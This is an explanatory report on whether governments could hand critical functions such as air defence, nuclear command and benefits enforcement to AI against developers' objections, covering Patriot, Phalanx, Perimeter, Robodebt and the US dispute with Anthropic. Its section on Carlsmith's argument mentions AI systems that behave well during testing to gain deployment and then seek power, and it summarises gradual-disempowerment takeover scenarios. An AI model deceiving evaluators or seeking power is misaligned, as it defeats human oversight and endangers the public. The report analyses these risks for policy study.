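# Could governments give AI control of critical functions over its developers' objections, and how do officials judge the risk?

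## What does it mean to put an AI in a control role against its developer's wishes?

An AI system holds a control role when its output takes effect in a critical function without a human first approving each decision. Critical functions are tasks whose failure could cause mass harm or disable the state, such as weapons release, nuclear command, power supply and emergency response. Governments run many of these functions and regulate most of the others, so they largely decide which machines are used in them. Some of the companies that train the most capable AI models consider their models unfit to select and attack targets without a human decision. Officials respond that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a state defends itself.

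Militaries have put machines in control roles for decades, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI. The Phalanx naval gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile defence can all select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. Defence contractors built those systems for that job, whereas companies train general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, for no particular job and leave customers to find the uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A developer that calls its model unfit for weapons release may mean little more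 than that it cannot give this assurance.

### Four levels of delegation

Delegation is the transfer of a decision from a person to a machine, in whole or in part. A missile-defence battery shows the degrees well. A Patriot battery detects and identifies objects with a phased-array radar and feeds the data to a control station, which manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated intercept point and, as it closes in, tracks the target with its own radar, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains. A battery of this general kind could run at any of four levels:

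1. The machine advises. The control station shows the crew a track and a probable identity. An officer compares that with radio traffic and flight plans, picks a target and fires.
2. The machine proposes and a person approves. The control station picks the target and works out the intercept, but nothing leaves the launcher until the operator agrees.
3. The machine acts and a person can veto. The launch goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time.
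4. The machine acts alone. Nobody is at the console, or the console has no way to stop a launch.

Levels three and four are control roles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the real Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode. These correspond roughly to levels two and three. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

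The operator formally keeps a choice until level four, but she can lose it in practice at level three if the system acts too quickly. Her veto is an informed decision only if the time before launch is longer than the time she needs to notice the alert, check it and press the button. Suppose the launch comes eight seconds after the alert, and she needs three seconds to notice it, ten to check the target's identity and one to press the button. She can still veto the launch, but only before she has finished checking the target. She is left with a policy of always trusting the machine or never trusting it, which she could choose without seeing the alert.

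Operators cannot always be given more time to decide. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* proposes a minimum delay of five seconds before lethal decisions on people or platforms, but exempts intercepts of inbound weapons such as missiles, because their arrival time limits how long an operator has to respond.

Patriot's combat record in the 2003 Iraq war suggests that a rule requiring human control does not by itself produce it. Patriot batteries made 11 launches, according to Breaking Defense, and two of them brought down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. When the Tornado was shot down, the batteries were in automatic mode, firing unless a human overrode them. The Army then introduced safety measures intended to put humans firmly in control, but a Patriot still shot down the F-18 afterward. Two aircraft are too few to give an error rate. Hawley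 describes the stretch between manual control and full, reliable automation as a "dangerous middle ground".

A person at level two who sees only what the machine shows has little ground for disagreeing with it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes disagreement even less likely. Human approval can also become a formality outside war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Starbucks in South Korea launched a tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written and that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed off without opening the attachments. According to the same reports, the slogan was added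 later and never submitted for approval. A government could thus truthfully say that a human approves every decision and still have an AI that is, in effect, in a control role. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system reaches the field, so the operator can do little to fix the problem then.

### Whose control, and over what

Not every step down the list is a loss of control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. They say this has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. The whole arrangement must be fast and strong enough to deal with whatever gets in the way (they call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study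 of regulation and feedback). And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Control in this sense always depends on who has it and at what level. Suppose a commander wants to stop every missile from reaching a city. If her crew has to approve each launch and is too slow, she lacks the capacity to achieve that goal. Moving the battery to level three takes control of the single shot away from the operator but may give the commander more control over the defence of the city. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who controls the flock through a dog without commanding each sheep. This is a large part of the case for delegation, and even a careful defence ministry could find it convincing.

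The case holds only while the other requirements are met. If a battery fires on an ally's aircraft, its sensing was inadequate, whatever else went wrong. The commander must also be able to redirect the battery when the situation changes, or she has lost the ability to reset its goals.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly enough to include an outage at a cloud provider, and they stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In arguments about catastrophe, the phrase usually covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Official definitions also differ in their details.

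### The developer's wishes

The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model. The deployer is the body that puts it to use, here usually a government agency or its contractor. A developer has four main ways of making its wishes known or felt:

- A usage policy sets out in writing what customers may and may not do with the model.
- A contract can turn those rules into binding terms or set them aside, as an "any lawful use" clause does by letting the government use the model for everything the law permits.
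- Refusals trained into the model cause it to decline certain requests, whoever makes them.
- Control of the servers on which the model runs lets the developer monitor use and cut a customer off.

How well any of these holds against a determined government is a separate matter. But they make it possible to tell three situations apart.

In the simplest case, the developer consents. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot missile system, advertises its "automated operations" along with the human override, so a military that puts a Patriot in automatic mode is not acting against the manufacturer's wishes.

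In another case, the developer objects and the government overrides it through law, contract terms or pressure. The dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is over such an attempt.

A developer may also object but be unable to stop the use because its model is open-weight, meaning that the trained parameters are public and anyone can run and change the model. An agency can download such a model, train it to stop refusing requests, and run it on its own machines. The usage policy may still forbid this, but the developer can't cut off access and may never learn of the use. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when models can be copied and modified outside controlled environments.

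If a developer refuses, a government can also switch to one that is willing. The new developer has then consented to the use, even though the first developer's reasons for refusing may apply just as well to the new model. A developer's consent is therefore weak evidence that its model is fit for the role.

A developer's objection can be technical or moral. "Our model misidentifies targets" is a technical claim. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers hold a good deal of information about their systems that outsiders lack, so an official who overrides such a claim is discarding evidence. "Machines should not decide to kill" is a moral claim, on which a company has no better standing than a voter or a minister. Developers tend to make both claims at once, and officials can answer the moral one without addressing the technical one.

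### Would anyone hand over control?

Whether governments would do any of this matters to the wider debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI systems to undermine human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The environment's contribution depends on how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach from there, and what it has permission to do. People decide these things, except when an AI obtains access that nobody meant to give it.

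A common objection is that a dangerous AI system could do little harm, because it would begin with no weapons or power stations and people would not give it power. Joseph Carlsmith, who goes on to answer this objection, illustrates it with aircraft. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, we would expect people not to fly, rather than planes to crash all the time. Accidents are also expensive, and he cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. If the danger were on the scale of a doomsday virus, the people in charge would be among the victims, so they would have a strong reason to be careful.

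*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5 per cent and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Both figures are his rough judgement. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful task, make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to represent what power would do for them. The developer's objection concerns the premise that people will deploy some such systems that go on to seek power in unintended and very damaging ways.

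He concedes that nobody will knowingly deploy a system that openly misbehaves, because it would be useless. He worries about the system that does well in testing. The people deciding whether to deploy it can be wrong about the system or about which harms and benefits to count. Tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet, and a system that can tell it is being tested may have reason to behave well until the test is over. The deployer gets the benefits, while others may suffer most of the harm. The deployer also loses more by waiting if a rival moves first.

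The number of deciders matters as well. If twenty governments each had a 2 per cent chance of making the fatal misjudgement, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would make it is about 33 per cent. (The numbers are invented. Real governments watch and copy each other, so their errors are not independent.)

Carlsmith thinks that in military conflict, or where competition is especially bad, some actors may even knowingly take a real though probably not overwhelming risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment. People have long risked their lives for victory or national strength. To illustrate the temptation, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be immense, and anyone who refused on principle would fall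 behind those who used them.

Carlsmith's argument requires only one actor with access to such a system, quite possibly a government, to find it useful and either miss the danger or decide to accept it. The system doesn't need a formal control role, and level one could be enough, because he counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, including through humans who follow its instructions.

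He also gives the strongest reason for doubt, which is that drug companies compete hard to be first without abandoning safety, possibly because markets, regulation and liability maintain minimum standards. This is somewhat reassuring about companies, but less so about defence ministries, which don't need an outside regulator's licence for each new weapon the way drug companies do for each new drug.

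Most of the routes Carlsmith describes depend on mistaken belief, and a developer that objects on technical grounds gives the government the information it lacked. A government that proceeds anyway either disbelieves the warning or accepts the risk. Carlsmith doubts that knowledge alone would stop it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions continued. He grants that harm from AI may be quicker and easier to trace to its source, which would make warnings more effective than they have been for climate change.

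### Handing it over a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may never be the single decision that the objection assumes a sensible person would refuse. In its account, no AI has to seek power or disobey. States have served their people reasonably well partly because of votes, and partly because they needed those people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, states need their people less and have less reason to respond to them. The paper's nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to its citizens.

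A state might give AI control of critical functions for three reasons: competition with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and tighter control. AI could tighten control because a system that its owners can control does not form its own power base or resist orders out of conviction. Each step toward giving AI this role can be reasonable on its own.

This argument assumes much less about any one government than Carlsmith's does, since none has to take a wild gamble, but it assumes much more about governments in general. It requires that most states respond to the same pressures, that those that hold back lose ground, and that agreements to hold back together fail. It also requires that governments look after people largely because they need them. The argument depends most on this last claim, which has the least support. Evidence from rentier states is suggestive, but law, habit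 and belief also restrain rulers, and nobody knows how long those restraints would last if rulers no longer needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that technical progress continues without interruption, as do related scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while states still depended on people for much of their work, disempowerment would stall too.

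For Kulveit and colleagues, a developer's consent doesn't remove the risk, because people can gradually lose control even while every system does exactly what its owner asked. Their remarks on security forces are relevant when a developer objects. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which has always limited what a government can do to its own population. Automating their work removes that limit. Training a model to refuse orders partly restores it, but gives a company that nobody elected the power to decide what is refused, which is exactly what officials object to.

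## Which critical functions have governments already handed to machines?

For more than forty years, governments have let machines fire at incoming missiles without a person approving the shot. They have also let very simple software decide which citizens owe the state money. As far as outsiders know, no government has let a machine decide to start a nuclear attack, though the Soviet Union came fairly close. Almost none of these machines resembles a general-purpose AI model, so these cases are better evidence of how governments behave than of how AI behaves.

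### Decisions too fast for people

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a ship's last defence. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers the final 1.5 kilometres in under five seconds. That is too little time for anyone to approve a shot, so the crew has to switch the gun to automatic before the missile arrives. The gun then tracks and fires on anything that moves like an incoming missile. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired on a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and hit the battleship USS Missouri without killing anyone.

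Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept a salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and radar data are more ambiguous. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode, but it stayed in the system because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

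When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in 1991, they came in too fast for crews to work through each engagement by hand, so operators switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no disaster, and Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with the mode, and wrote a paper on the subject, but his warnings had no effect.

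On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the second jet's crew did not know that there was a fault in their "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some such failures set off no cockpit warning.

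A Patriot battery in the area was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were in the air. It also did not have the codes for the unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

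As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had made the criteria broad to cover missiles from all over the world. The battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, that the battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, and that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

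Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew chose to launch. The summary also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, by which the inquiry meant that the battery was cut off from headquarters. On either account, the crew could have held fire, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Commanders then tried to put a person back in charge. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher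 fired. The missile killed Nathan White, whom The Register (2004) identifies as the pilot of a Navy jet returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The new safeguard left the final decision to a human, but the effect of his order depended on a setting that he had either forgotten or never known about. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, some allied pilots whose aircraft a Patriot radar had locked on to took evasive action and made frantic calls to get the battery to break off.

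Accounts of the causes differ. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board found eight contributory factors, most of them on the ground. Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing its crews badly. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the accident to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during Patriot's development. On that view, a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction. The same problem applies to general-purpose models, whose developers may never have met the soldiers who use them.

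Electricity grids have relied on automatic decisions for longer than air defences have. When a tree or lightning short-circuits a high-voltage line, a protective relay has to disconnect it within a fraction of a second, before the fault damages equipment or disrupts the generators. Nobody could approve or veto the decision in that time. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio treated a badly overloaded line as a short circuit and switched it off. The load moved to other lines, more relays tripped, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Regulators tightened the rules for relay settings, but the grid still depends on relays. The Army also kept Patriot's automatic mode. When people are too slow to do a job themselves, accidents lead to better settings and more training, but rarely to the removal of automatic control.

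### Lost communications

A commander who expects to lose contact with her forces must decide beforehand what they may do without her. In the 1950s, American officials feared that a Soviet strike would kill the president or cut him off from the military. President Eisenhower therefore authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to consult him. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published documents showing this decades later. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy and then Johnson nevertheless kept some form of advance authorisation.

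Eisenhower handed the decision to other people. Soviet engineers, worried about the same kind of strike, gave part of it to a machine. Western writers often describe their system, Perimeter, as an automatic doomsday device. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a more limited account, which draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. As he describes it, Perimeter was to work like this:

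1. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system would check whether its links to the military's General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

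The designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it, so the machine established who held authority and people made the final decision. But the officers would have had very little to base that decision on. They would have been underground with no superior to call, and the main evidence that their country was under attack would have come from the system itself. A Patriot crew was in a better position to doubt its machine because it had a minute to spare and a radio relay.

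Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to make nuclear war less likely. A leader with an uncertain warning of attack, and perhaps ten minutes to respond, might launch for fear of losing the chance. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. The argument is good if the sensors are reliable and the officers are steady. It doesn't show that Perimeter deterred anyone, because Moscow kept the system secret. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in use. No accidental launch has followed, but outsiders can't judge its safety record because they know nothing about false alarms.

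In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by watching a video feed, and Russian jamming often cuts this link in the last few hundred metres of the flight. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that this vulnerability made AI-enabled weapons necessary in the war. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that part of the image and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video.

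A person has chosen the target, so the drone is closer to an older homing missile than to a weapon that selects its own targets. But once the link to the pilot is gone, nobody can call the drone off. If the software loses the truck it was following and locks onto an ambulance, the pilot won't find out in time.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the technology cuts the number of drones an army needs per hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half, on average. Outsiders can't easily check these wartime estimates, but an army short of drones and pilots would have strong reason to adopt the technology even if the gain were half as large.

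Some manufacturers claim to have gone further. The company behind Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had attacked Russian forces on a small scale without an operator's involvement. That would put the drones at level four, where the machine acts alone. The claim rests on the company's word, and the company has a commercial interest in making it.

### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

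On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, known as AutoWarCom. It would mostly buy equipment and prepare forces, which is a smaller handover to machines than its name suggests. According to Army Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth's memo proposes a headquarters under a four-star officer, with its own staff, budget and purchasing authority. The command would identify the drones and robots that the armed services all need, and support the commanders who run operations in each region.

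Nothing in the mission as published takes a firing decision away from a person. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Legally, that phrase forbids less than most readers would guess.

Hegseth justified the command by the speed of change and the low cost of the new weapons. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People fly most of those drones by remote control, so the figure is a better argument for cheap drones than for autonomous ones. Hegseth also told his audience that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly,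 with engineers and soldiers working together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In early December the command was still a plan. Hegseth had set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it under Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. A memo they issued on 30 November set the near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team was to send guidance to the armed forces, including instructions on new careers in robotics, by 4 December. It was to consult Congress about the command's special powers by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

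Congress may not support the new command. Vincent reports that a command of this kind needs authorisation in law. But according to the National Law Review, the president can create it himself and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body with weaker purchasing powers, but the provision is only in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Support for AutoWarCom in that bill looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

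Money is another obstacle. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill that may not pass. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion defence version of such a bill "is not going to happen", though a bill of about $100 billion might have better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*.

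West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The National Law Review notes that the Pentagon office behind Project Agincourt is already operating and can steer investment and testing regardless of what happens to the command. Meanwhile, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, has ordered it to prioritise buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery, rockets and missiles, by fiscal year 2028.

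Any real transfer of decisions is more likely to come through equipment than through a new headquarters. One candidate is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let a single operator direct many different unmanned vehicles. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, companies are competing for up to $100 million in awards. The general who led the sponsoring group wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. The software would then turn these into instructions for the machines. Strasiser says it "places the operator at the center".

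How carefully an operator can check decisions depends on how many requests she receives. Suppose each vehicle needs her approval once every five minutes. She has five minutes per request with one vehicle but only fifteen seconds with twenty, less if several requests arrive together, and she still has to keep track of the other nineteen. The Pentagon could therefore add vehicles until she was approving decisions without checking them, all without changing its rule on human judgement.

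### Too few people for the work

Civil agencies have automated because they have more cases than their staff can handle. Benefits offices are not critical in the way that nuclear command is, but two of them have shown that even a simple automated system can harm many people.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only a single figure for each year. The computer divided that annual figure by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported.

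Suppose someone was unemployed and on benefits for the first half of the year, truthfully reported no income during that time, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. The computer would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year and find thirteen fortnights of apparently undeclared income. The figures in this example are invented, but the method is real. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week.

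Anyone who received a letter could contest the figure, but had to find payslips that were often years old. Otherwise, the averaged debt could stand. This was level three, where the machine acts unless a person stops it, and here that person was the one who had received the letter. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people before it conceded in court that averaging gave no lawful basis for them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the law might not permit the method.

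From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a statistical model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. An official reviewed the applications with high scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the official received no explanation of why a case had scored high. The rules were also harsh, and a family that had made a small paperwork mistake could have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

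The software was only one cause of the harm. Dutch politicians had demanded toughness after a widely publicised benefits fraud in 2013, and officials and courts applied the all-or-nothing rule for years. The model helped determine whom the rule affected. In both countries the software worked much as officials had intended, so these cases are closer to what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, systems that do harm while working as intended, than to a machine escaping control.

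### Announcements that exceed the power

Governments sometimes delegate less than they claim. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents through the state's online portal. The agency that runs the portal had built Diella with Microsoft.

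The presidential decree that followed made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so he legally held the power and was accountable for its use. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, but his government gave no details at the launch about how humans would oversee it. If Diella only ranks bids for officials to approve, it is at level two. If it awards contracts itself, it has real authority over public money, though still not over a critical function. The title of minister doesn't show which of these it does. The title did bring Albania a lot of attention while Rama was pressing for membership of the European Union, to which corruption is a serious obstacle.

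The United Arab Emirates has more money and a broader programme. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, a role that is at level one. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, plans to run the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027 and to automate all of its processes. In October 2025 it introduced AutoGov, a service that renews licences and pays bills for residents who have agreed to it. AutoGov acts without approval of each step, but it handles low-stakes matters, where a mistake means a duplicate payment or a late permit.

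Political display can still matter later. A leader who has told the world that an AI runs procurement will find it awkward to announce that he has taken the job back. Staff who know he wants the system to succeed also have a reason to approve its proposals.

### Where general-purpose models fit

Four conditions recur in this history: decisions needed faster than people can make them, lost communications, a shortage of staff, and a leader who wants to look modern. Some of these conditions favour the use of general-purpose models more than others do.

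Tasks that require extreme speed favour narrow machines. A Phalanx has fewer than five seconds to act, and a large language model typically takes seconds to produce an answer. But in much military and security work, such as responding to a cyberattack or turning a day's surveillance into a list of possible targets, a model that takes a few seconds easily beats a person who takes an hour. A staff competing with a faster enemy staff is under the same pressure to use machines as a Phalanx crew, though it has more time to recognise that pressure.

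The largest models run in data centres, which a jammed drone cannot reach. A military that wants a model to keep working without a link has to put a smaller one on the vehicle, and many of the best candidates are open-weight. Militaries will therefore tend to use models that no developer can monitor or switch off in the same situations where lost communications give them their strongest practical reason to do without human approval.

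General-purpose models are best suited to relieving staff shortages. Reading files, drafting decisions and turning an officer's sentence into orders for twenty vehicles all involve language, which earlier machines handled badly. The models also suit governments that want AI for display, since a chatbot can have a name and give a speech to parliament. They are therefore more likely to enter government as advisers or drafters than as operators of weapons. They could then move into control roles much as Patriot did. Officials install a capability with a warning attached, it performs well under pressure, and they gradually stop heeding the warning.

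Governments have so far kept some decisions for people. No state has publicly let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, and even the Soviet designers left the final decision to officers in a bunker. People also still decide whether to go to war and, claims like Saker's aside, mostly still make the deliberate choice of whom to kill. Leaders and commanders usually have at least minutes to make these decisions, and they often strongly want to keep them, a wish that law and custom reinforce. Neither reason keeps people in charge of decisions that leaders consider routine, such as those in Robodebt, which its designers regarded as bookkeeping.

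In these cases, developers rarely objected. Contractors built Phalanx and Patriot to fire automatically, the Australian and Dutch agencies ran their own schemes, and Ukrainian companies advertise autonomy. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril are co-directing a Pentagon project on the future of war that Hegseth announced alongside AutoWarCom. The best-known earlier refusal came from Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested, but that contract was for analyzing drone footage, an advisory task.

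The warnings came from inside government instead. Hawley warned the Army about Patriot, the department's lawyers questioned income averaging, and Bundy told Kennedy about the commanders' authority. The people in charge went ahead in all three cases. The dispute over Claude is so unusual because it involves a supplier that can withhold the machine, which none of them faced.

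## Has a government tried to override a developer's limits?

The United States tried in 2026. Its Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, so the department excluded the company from its systems and from its contractors' military work. One federal court has found that the government retaliated illegally. Another has upheld the exclusion under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. There is no public evidence that Claude has done either of the things Anthropic refused to allow.

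### The contract and its two limits

The Department of War began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the department's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

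National security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. The policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. Its influence came from the contract and from how it had trained the model beforehand.

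The two limits were narrow. A ban on autonomous killing appears to allow level two, where a model picks targets for an officer to approve. Neither limit covered power grids or emergency response, so the department could have given Claude a control role there without breaking either.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract it signed.

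Amodei defended the limit on weapons on technical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His reasons for the limit on surveillance were partly technical too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not give Americans much protection.

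### A question about a raid

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a software company that works with Anthropic. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had then asked Palantir whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied the executive disapproved because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters.

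The litigation cleared up only part of this. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. According to Judge Lin's order, the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the department acted that the company had no objection. According to the conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the court papers identify the operation as the Maduro raid only through press reports that Anthropic filed.

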